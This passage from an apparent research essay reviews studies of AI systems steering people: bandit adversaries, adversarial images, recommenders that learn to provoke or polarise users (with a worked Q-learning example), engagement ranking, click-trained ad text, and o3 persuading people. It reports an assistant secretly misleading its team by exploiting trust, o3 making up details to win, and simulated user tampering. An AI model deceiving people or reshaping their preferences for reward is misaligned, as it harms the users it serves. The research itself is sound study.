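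The bandit adversary got the imitation to choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, but its success rate with real people was about six points lower. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also raise the more general problem that the imitation learns from ordinary games, while an adversary pushes players into unusual situations, where the imitation's predictions may be poor.

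Steering people this way therefore requires plenty of data about the relevant people in the relevant situation. Such data is hard for a laboratory to collect, but much easier for a company that records millions of choices a day.

### Does stated psychology do better?

A program that uses explicit psychology might steer people much better than one that has only learned from data. If so, keeping psychology out of a system would at least make it less effective. The bandit game offers some evidence on this, because researchers tried many different approaches in the contest it comes from.

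Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the contest in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They asked researchers to arrange 25 rewards for each of two options over 100 trials, so that people would choose one option as often as possible. Some entrants would be "choice architects", who rely on qualitative principles, such as that first impressions count. Others would be "choice engineers", who use a quantitative model to predict each choice and then search for the schedule that works best on the model. There are about 6 × 10^46 possible schedules, too many to try them all.

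Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein ran simulations with Q-learning as the player. An architect's schedule, with all the rewards for the target at the start and all the other rewards at the end, led it to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. An engineer's schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64 per cent, but one optimised for a different model of choice reached only 53 per cent, less than the architect's rule of thumb. As with the swapped adversaries, a detailed model helped only when it matched the player.

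*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that choice engineering was the most successful method. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), more than 3,000 people took part, and the best schedule relied on a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). That schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or qualitative intuition.

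But architects won another part of the contest. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a program called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which uses no quantitative model of choice. Its designers started from the idea that people like to discover a pattern and dislike losing it. One of them recalls in *Behind RaCaS* that colleagues who tried early schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic.

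RaCaS rewards clicks on the target in a pattern that players can work out. At first, every second click is rewarded, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before the intervals shorten again towards the end. If a player tries the other option, the pattern stops and starts again only once she has gone back to the target. RaCaS places some of the other option's rewards on trials when the target is also due to give one, so a player who has worked out the pattern will choose the target and miss them. It places the rest in the last few trials.

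Players chose the target over the other option 69.8 per cent of the time. The designers entered two slightly different versions, which reached 70.4 and 69.2 per cent, and both did better than every other entry.

Both teams seem to have won the same contest, almost certainly because it had two tracks that the organisers judged separately. Entrants in the static track had to fix the whole schedule in advance, while those in the dynamic track submitted a program that could react to each player's choices. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, so if it beat every other entry and the CATIE schedule was still the best of its kind, the CATIE schedule must have won the static track.

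The two versions of RaCaS beat the best static schedule by roughly two to eight percentage points, which implies that the schedule scored about 65 per cent. Some of RaCaS's lead may come from reacting to players, and that part would be little evidence about whether the idea behind it was better than CATIE.

Even among static schedules, the engineers' advantage over good intuition was small. The team behind RaCaS also entered static schedules based on intuition, and the better one reached roughly 64 per cent, which was not significantly different from the winner's score. Hebrew University's statement that CATIE clearly beat intuition could still be true of the other intuitive entries.

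However, the contest compared quantitative with qualitative methods, not tacit with stated knowledge. Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev, who study how people make decisions, built CATIE from tendencies they could name, such as inertia, the tendency to keep making the same choice. RaCaS's designers also started from a psychological principle they could state in a sentence.

The closest thing to a contest entry with no stated psychology is the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which played the same game outside the contest. It got people to choose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent for RaCaS. The two programs faced different people, so one shouldn't make much of how close the figures are, but there is no sign here that starting from stated psychology made a program better at this task. Both programs hid the other option's rewards at moments when the player was committed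 to the target, a tactic that the designers of RaCaS wrote in by hand and the adversary found in training.

It is also unclear whether the psychology that inspired RaCaS explains why it works. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they cannot tell whether players were drawn to predictability, a feeling of control or something else. They also describe a vicious circle in which players rarely tried the other option, usually found nothing when they did, and so tried it even less. That might account for much of the preference even if players had no liking for patterns. The designers could then be wrong about why their method works, just as Susie was wrong about why she reliably annoyed Joe.

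RaCaS was bad for its players, whatever the mechanism. They were trying to win as much as possible, but won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would expect from clicking at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Some players may have split their choices evenly because they happened to find rewards behind the option the program steered people away from, so the gap does not prove that the bias caused the whole loss. But it suggests that people did worse by their own standards when they let the program steer them, as the working definition of manipulation requires.

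*Learning to Lie* describes a more direct comparison, in a game where three people and an AI assistant answer trivia questions as a team. The assistant secretly tries to make the team do badly, using a model of how much its teammates trust it to decide when to mislead them. The researchers tried one model based on existing literature and another based on data, and the assistant could harm the team with either. So a program could exploit people's trust without a model of trust based on the literature.

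### Images that shift what people see

Programs can also influence what people see, sometimes without any data about how people react. Image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures, are easy to fool with *adversarial images*. For example, someone can take a photograph of a dog and use the network itself to find small changes to the pixels that make it label the photograph "cat". Most people would still see a dog. If such changes also affected people, a network that had only learned to label photographs could be used to find weaknesses in human vision.

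Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that small image changes designed to mislead neural networks also affect people, but only slightly. In one experiment, people looked at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture didn't show one. The researchers had altered one version to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and gave the other the same pattern of changes flipped from left to right, which mostly destroys its effect on networks. People picked the version with the unflipped pattern about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect appeared even when no colour value could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it grew with larger changes.

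Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers had already warned against reading too much into such agreement between people and networks in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They reanalysed an earlier study of strange synthetic images that networks confidently label as familiar objects. In one of the study's experiments, people chose among 48 labels for each image. Nearly 90 per cent of them agreed with the network more often than chance, but a person could meet that standard by agreeing on 2 images out of 48. On average, people agreed with the network on only about 10 per cent of the images, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

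Dujmović and colleagues suspected that even this agreement came from educated guesses. For example, a network classified an image of a glowing orange curve as a volcano with high confidence. People might well choose "volcano" too if none of the other labels has anything to do with orange curves. When the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, and chose similarly plausible labels for nine other images, agreement fell from 49.8 to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

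Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, report much larger effects with a different kind of network. A *robustified* network's training includes adversarial images with the correct labels, so small changes fool it less easily. The researchers used ordinary and robustified networks to alter photographs of animals, limiting the total change to the pixels. They then showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them which of nine kinds of animal they had seen.

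The changes to photographs found by ordinary networks had almost no effect on people's answers. With a robustified network and the largest change allowed, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people reported it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Mixing in a real photograph of that animal, within the same limit, had no effect. The researchers designed the changes without data from human subjects, although people had labelled the photographs that the networks learned from.

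It is debatable whether this counts as fooling people. To get a robustified network to classify an image as a cat, you have to add things that look like parts of a cat, and someone who then reports a cat may simply be describing the new picture. But the network found a way to redraw the animal with very little change, without information about how people had responded to earlier attempts.

These studies conflict less than the figures suggest, because they used different networks, changed the images by different amounts and tested different things. A network may find changes that affect people even if it is generally poor at predicting what they will see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images to which two robustified networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They showed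 1,008 of these images to 60 people and had them choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the study predicted people's answers about half of the time, whereas the majority answer of other people predicted them about 85 per cent of the time.

That comparison is unfair to the four networks. When two networks give different answers and a person must choose between them, exactly one network matches the person's choice, so the four were bound to score about 50 per cent on average. A fairer test used 17 other robustified networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

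## What do recommenders and advertising systems learn from clicks?

Outside the laboratory, large platforms use records of people's reactions to train recommenders, the programs that choose what each user sees next.

One of the older methods, *collaborative filtering*, needs no information about the people or the content beyond who clicked on what. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) explains that the method starts from a table of these clicks, with a row for each user and a column for each item. To guess whether Ann will like a video, the program averages other users' reactions to it, giving more weight to users whose rows resemble hers. If people who watched the same forty videos as Ann also watched a forty-first, the program will probably recommend it to her soon.

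Many newer recommenders use a neural network that takes in facts about a user, her history and an item, and outputs the probability that she will click. Training adjusts the network whenever its prediction differs from what she did. The trained network is a tacit model of the user, in the sense used earlier. The platform then puts the items with the highest predicted probabilities at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

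A system that shows the item with the best predicted reaction is *myopic*, because it ignores how today's items affect tomorrow's clicks. Reinforcement learning can take those later clicks into account.

### Using a weakness and changing a preference

A recommender can exploit a weakness that people already have, or it can change what they want. A feed that keeps a tired viewer watching until one in the morning exploits tiredness she already had. But if weeks of angry clips make her want angrier clips than she used to, the feed has changed her preferences, and the change may last after she stops using it.

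Such a change is not always manipulation under the working definition. For example, a feed might introduce her to chess, and she might be glad it did.

An invented example shows how a program could learn to change a user. Suppose that she is either neutral or provoked, and that the program can show her moderate or inflammatory items. When neutral, she clicks on 50 per cent of moderate items and 30 per cent of inflammatory ones. When provoked, she clicks on 20 per cent of moderate items and 80 per cent of inflammatory ones. Each inflammatory item she sees while neutral has a one in five chance of provoking her, and she then stays provoked.

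The program earns 1 for each click. It also has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that each click counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have done one item earlier. If the user starts in N and the program always shows moderate items, its expected total is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.0. If it always shows inflammatory items, it does worse at first, but once she is in P its expected total from then on is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8.0. The value V of starting in N is then

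V = 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8.0 + 0.8 × V),

which gives V ≈ 6.21. So it pays to provoke her. This takes five inflammatory items on average and costs the program about one click in total, after which it gains an extra 0.3 clicks on every item.

The result depends on how much weight the program gives later clicks. With a discount factor of γ, the two strategies are equally good when 0.5 × (1 − 0.8γ) = 0.3 × (1 − γ) + 0.16γ, which gives γ ≈ 0.77. Below that, leaving her in N is the better strategy. An engineer who changed the setting from 0.7 to 0.8, perhaps to make users return more often, would change how the program treats her without entering any information about people.

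The program could learn all this by Q-learning, the formula that stood in for a human player in the bandit contest. It stores one number, Q, for each combination of state and item, and updates the number after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is 1 if she clicked and 0 if she didn't, *s′* is her next state, the maximum is over the items *a′* that the program could show her there, and α sets how fast the program learns. With enough experience and a gradually falling α, the numbers approach these values:

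| State | Item | Chance of a click | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | moderate | 0.5 | 6.09 |
| N | inflammatory | 0.3 | 6.21 |
| P | moderate | 0.2 | 7.40 |
| P | inflammatory | 0.8 | 8.00 |

The program shows whichever item has the higher number in the user's current state, so it shows inflammatory items in both N and P. Suppose it shows her one in N, and she doesn't click but moves to P. Then r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) = 0 + 0.9 × 8.00 = 7.20, which is more than 6.21, the stored number for inflammatory items in N. The stored number therefore goes up even though she ignored the item, because the item made her more likely to click later.

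The program can do this with only four stored numbers, none of which stands for anger. It needs some signal that differs between the two states, such as her last few clicks, but it doesn't use the labels "neutral" and "provoked". It also doesn't store the chance that an item will provoke her, though someone who knew the training method might be able to work that out from the numbers.

A myopic program, with a discount factor of 0, would choose moderate items in N. It might still provoke her by accident. If it showed a random item one time in ten to keep learning, about one item in twenty would be inflammatory, and she would have a 63 per cent chance of being in P after 100 items. Once she was there, the program would show her mostly inflammatory items because those now got the most clicks. She would end up in the same state as before, even though the program never learned that moving her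 there was worthwhile.

### Simulated recommenders that change their users

A low discount factor can fail as a safeguard. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting its users better or by changing who its users are and what they like so that they become easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users *hidden* if the learner does not act on it, and they investigated what might reveal it.

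In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point from its score now and adds one point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Programs that had already been cooperating tended to have high scores at copying time, so cooperation spread. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also settled on cooperation in three of five runs, without any copying.

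Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, those with population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it. They tried moving the recommenders between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

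Companies do something similar to population-based training when they try several versions of a feed and keep the one that retains the most users. This is an example of *outer-loop selection*, in which people repeatedly choose, discard and repair systems or outputs, favouring whatever looks good to them. Even if every version is myopic, the company may select one that happens to change people in ways that keep them coming back.

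In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define *user tampering* as what a recommender does when it raises its future reward by changing what its users want or believe. Their causal diagram includes the path that designers intend, from a recommendation to the user's recorded behaviour to the reward, and also the path through the user's mind described earlier. The recommender never observes the user's opinions directly. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but they will probably react differently to an article about national politics.

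A recommender might be able to change users' preferences but never learn to use that ability. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a recommender exploits user tampering only if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. In the two-state example, the program with a discount factor of 0.9 meets this condition, because it would show moderate items in state N if inflammatory ones could not provoke anyone. The myopic program does not, because it would make the same choices in both worlds.

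They then trained a Q-learning program on five simulated users with different politics. In each session the program made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It observed only how many items from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked on. A "strong left" user began by clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing items and 10 per cent of the others. Each right-wing item shown made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones.

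With left-wing users, the program showed centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session, which helped it identify their politics. It then showed mostly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing items, which they were now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on simulated users who were absent from its training. It did not use a polarising strategy on the centrist user, whom it could not influence.

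However, a crude program that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner ended up tampering even though a less harmful strategy would have done about as well. The result also suggests that deliberate tampering gained few extra clicks, even in a simulation that made it possible. The crude program must have polarised some users too, since a third of its early recommendations came from each source.

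*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which users with certain tastes chose more predictably and so were easier to engage. A reinforcement learner moved most users towards those tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement. A myopic recommender, which also moved users but less far, scored 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the myopic recommender got 1.99 and the reinforcement learner got −0.08, which means that the choices it led users to make had almost no value by those tastes.

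When the researchers penalised the learner for moving users away from their initial tastes, or from how their tastes would have developed with random recommendations, engagement fell to 5.28 but the score by initial tastes rose to 6.21. With real people, a company could apply this penalty only if it could predict how their tastes would change, so the researchers also trained a network to do that. Their protection against manipulation therefore requires a model of humans, which the proposal for human-blind systems would leave out.

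All these simulations assume that users change in the ways the recommenders exploit. Krueger and colleagues say that their users drift "by construction", Kasirzadeh and Evans call their account of polarisation greatly simplified, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation. The simulations are good evidence that a learner with no concept of opinion can find and use a way of changing opinions if there is one, but they don't show whether real people change in these ways.

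### What engagement ranking does to a feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two lists of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. One list had the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown the person, and the other had the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users answered questions about every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers normally vary). The difference was 0.75 among political tweets. The chosen tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

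This looks like exploitation partly because the ranking seems to hold people's attention in part with political tweets they would rather not see. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, people rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking switched on.

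However, across all tweets, political or not, people slightly preferred the tweets selected by the ranking. Their stated wishes may also be an imperfect guide to good judgement. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell overall, but almost entirely because there were fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

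An experiment that removes toxic content is better evidence that such content holds people's attention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less of it spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), the 742 participants used a browser extension the researchers built. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content makes people curious.

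People stay longer for toxic content, and they rate the angry political tweets selected by an engagement ranking lower than what they would otherwise have seen. Someone might click on an ugly argument out of curiosity and be glad she did, but these findings make a good case that deployed recommenders exploit attention in ways many users would not choose. A click predictor can do this without any concept of anger or curiosity, because it only has to learn which posts get reactions.

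### Do feeds change what people think?

It is harder to show that feeds change people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the real X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model identified posts that were hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms, and a browser extension moved those posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds.

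After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. So re-ranking a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, at least briefly.

But the researchers chose the direction of the change, and the change did not significantly affect how much people used or interacted with X. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If that is generally true, a recommender trained on engagement would gain little by making people dislike the other party, and might never learn to do it.

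A larger experiment points the same way. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the same election. The alternatives, for example, promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or added news from reliable sources. On average, they reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If polarising people reliably kept them on a platform, the alternatives should have reduced time spent on all three. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people may have seen their usual feeds on their phones.

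The simulated polarisation in Kasirzadeh and Evans also depends on the assumption, based on earlier research, that people harden their views when they see the other side's material. But Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. A recommender that used the simulated strategy on real people might therefore lose clicks.

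The best evidence that a commercial feed changes opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the study randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who were moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how hostile they were to the other party.

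Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This is a little like the permanent state P in the worked example, except that some of what persists is the list of accounts people follow. These lasting follows could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 election, found no political effects.

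Even so, this doesn't show user tampering. X's algorithm may promote activists only because their posts get immediate reactions, in which case the change in opinion would be a side effect, as it was for the myopic program. Telling the difference would require knowing what the same training would have produced if posts had no effect on opinions. A company could look for signs of tampering in its own records. A recommender that had learned to tamper might, like the simulated recommenders, repeatedly show people items that they rarely click on but that make them click more later.

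Other experiments have found little effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site designed to look like YouTube. Making the recommendations more partisan had no detectable polarising effect. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Academic experiments also cannot reliably detect very small effects, according to an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023). An effect too small to measure in half an hour could still add up over years, or it could fade by the next day.

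So there is much more evidence that deployed recommenders exploit people's attention than that they change people's preferences to get more clicks. The X experiment shows that a feed can shift opinions modestly, but none of these field experiments shows a recommender getting fewer clicks at first in order to make a person more profitable later. That may be because recommenders rarely do this, or because outsiders can't inspect the training and records that would reveal it.

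### Advertisements trained on clicks

Advertising systems often have a narrower aim than feeds, such as a single click. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published a detailed account of training one in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). The system, AdLlama, is a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses which versions to run and can edit them first.

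Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and target audience. Meta's researchers took pairs of these texts and trained a *reward model*, a network that scores texts, to give a higher score *r* to the one with the higher click rate. In the standard method they used, the model's probability that text A beats text B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance. The researchers then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write texts with high scores, with penalties for long texts and for straying too far from the model's original style. Companies train chatbots in much the same way, but on people's ratings rather than the clicks of thousands of Facebook users.

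Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024, comparing it with a similar model that had learned only to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers who got AdLlama had a click rate 6.7 per cent higher, at about 3.3 clicks per 100 views instead of 3.1. The reported standard error is compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent. AdLlama had learned only from past clicks, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that also training it on the results of its own advertisements could help it discover new trends.

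It is unclear whether any of this gain came from manipulation. A text might get more clicks because it explains the product better or because it makes people afraid of missing out, and we can't tell which from the click rate alone. Data on what people bought and whether they later regretted it would help. The researchers considered training on purchases but chose clicks because purchases are rarer and so give a noisier signal.

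AdLlama began as a general language model trained on a great deal of text about people, so it isn't human-blind and can presumably explain why a sense of urgency sells. But the reward model that guided its training only outputs a score. That reward model could favour texts that exploit a weakness without being able to state what the weakness is, and AdLlama would learn to write such texts without anyone asking for them.

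People at these companies often know the psychology even when the system cannot state it. Staff at Twitter decided that lingering on a tweet was worth predicting. Meta trained its earlier advertising model on examples produced with instructions such as "empathize", "make actionable" and "pose as a question", which are familiar copywriting techniques. A company can also see from its tests that a new version keeps people watching later at night, and its staff can easily guess why. An inspector who questioned only the program would miss all of this, and might learn much more from the people who chose its reward and decided to keep it running.

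## Can a language model persuade people without working out what they think?

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can ask people what they believe and care about, then choose its arguments to suit. Human persuaders often do this. Someone who wants a friend to become vegan might first find out whether the friend cares more about animals or about the time she spends cooking. If chatbots had to work like this, one that was bad at working out what people think would also be bad at persuading them, and a human-blind chatbot would have little influence on anybody.

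*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuading people depends on working out what they think. The study used o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that works through a problem before it replies. The model failed at a game that required it to find out what another player knew and wanted, but it persuaded real people at least as often as human persuaders did.

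### Predicting people and planning to change them

*Theory of mind* is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists often test it with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and someone moves the marble to a box. The psychologists then ask where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she believes the marble is still there. But a child, or a language model, could also get this right by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about Sally's beliefs.

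Moore and colleagues call the second approach *associative* theory of mind because it links observable things to the behaviour that usually follows. *Causal* theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so it also helps answer questions such as what Sally would do if somebody told her about the box. *Planning theory of mind* means using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change those states. A feed that predicts how long a viewer will watch has, at most, something like associative theory of mind.

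### A game of telling and withholding

In Moore and colleagues' game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or have no effect on each of three things. In one scenario, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. Each player likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each one, and the two players' preferences differ. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

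The table shows a simple example adapted from the paper, with illustrative numbers where the paper gives none. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally, and counts any effect she doesn't know about as zero.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
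| C | −1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C, and the persuader wants her to choose A. If he tells her that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, she switches to A. If he also tells her about B's two advantages, she chooses B and he loses. Every game has this structure, so a persuader can't win by saying nothing or by saying everything.

Random talk rarely works either. Suppose a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating himself, and loses if he reveals either of the two harmful ones. His chance of winning is

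P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The first factor is the chance that he avoids both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that he then hits both useful ones. P is highest at *n* = 6, where it is only about 7.5 per cent.

The game has two versions. In the *shown* version, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, so he can win with a single well-chosen message. In the *hidden* version he can't see this, so he has to ask, work out which facts would change the target's choice, and then reveal them.

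### Three kinds of target

In the first experiment, the target was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It truthfully answers questions about its knowledge and tastes but never volunteers information. It believes every fact the persuader reveals and always picks the proposal with the highest score. If two proposals tie, it sticks with the one it preferred earlier. Flattery, stories and appeals to authority have no effect on it.

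In the second experiment, people played the target. The researchers assigned them tastes and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. The third experiment used people's own values, estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Target | Version | o3 won | Human persuaders won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | hidden | 6% | 29% |
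| Rational bot | shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | shown | 94% | 54% |

o3 did very well against the bot when it could see the bot's knowledge and tastes, but no better than chance when it couldn't. Human persuaders did about equally well in both versions. Their average was low, but some won every game they played.

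o3's weakness in the hidden version disappeared when the targets were people. It led human persuaders by 17 and 6 percentage points in that version, though these leads could be due to chance. Its leads in the shown version were statistically significant in both experiments.

Each figure for the bot is based on about 200 games, but those for human targets are based on only 18 to 62. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, didn't fit her assigned or estimated values. This removed between 39 and 78 per cent of the completed games, depending on the experiment and version. The 94 per cent figure, for instance, is 17 wins in the 18 games that remained out of 83 completed.

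The researchers excluded games based on a choice made before the persuader had said anything, so the exclusions probably didn't favour o3. When they put the excluded games back, o3 significantly beat human persuaders in the hidden version of the third experiment too, but its advantage from seeing the target's values in that experiment was no longer significant. The evidence that o3 can persuade people in the hidden version is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

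### How o3 won

Moore and colleagues counted how often persuaders revealed a fact and asked what the target knew or liked. In the hidden version with the bot, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. o3 often revealed so many facts that it ruined its chances of persuading the target.

With human targets, o3 almost stopped asking questions. In the hidden version of the second experiment, it asked 0.4 questions per game and revealed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 and revealed 1.9. It behaved similarly when people used their own values. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned in training that long, informative answers earn rewards, or may have just produced familiar arguments about each topic.

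The model also made things up. In one conversation about ocean energy, the target asked how proposal B would help marine life. The game specified only that it would, but o3 described floating devices with light moorings and said that 2 per cent of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The target eventually chose B.

The data don't clearly show that o3 won by overwhelming people with facts. Persuaders were not significantly more likely to succeed in games where they revealed more distinct facts, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success. With so few games, a moderate effect of the number of facts could easily have gone unnoticed.

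The human targets also made persuasion easier. Unlike the bot, they volunteered what they wanted, and they handled ties differently. Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after each conversation in the second experiment, and found that o3 would have won only 2 per cent of the hidden games instead of 51. Human persuaders would also have won only 2 per cent. People's choices differed from the bot's in 39 per cent of all the games, and about half of those were ties, where the target, as far as she knew, lost nothing by switching to the persuader's proposal. Some of the apparent persuasive skill may therefore be people's willingness to go along with someone when they see no reason not to.

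### Persuasion without much exploitation

Under the working definition, manipulation has to work through a weakness in the target's judgement. The second experiment can test for this because the researchers knew what each target was supposed to want. Human targets never chose a worse proposal than the rational bot would have chosen after the same conversation, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one. These figures combine o3's games with those of human persuaders, but they show no sign that o3 led people to reason badly.

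A persuaded target always misses her best option, because the persuader's proposal is by design never the one that a fully informed target would choose. The second experiment paid targets a dollar for each optimal choice, and their average bonus was nine cents. As in the bandit game, the mistake came from how the evidence was selected, since a perfect reasoner who trusted the persuader would also make it.

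It is harder to say what happened when people used their own values. Moore and colleagues think persuaders probably changed what some targets cared about, and those choices have no correct answer to check them against. Some targets may also have believed o3's invented details because they sounded precise. If so, o3 should be less persuasive when people can check those details, but the experiment didn't test this.

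### What o3's failure leaves open

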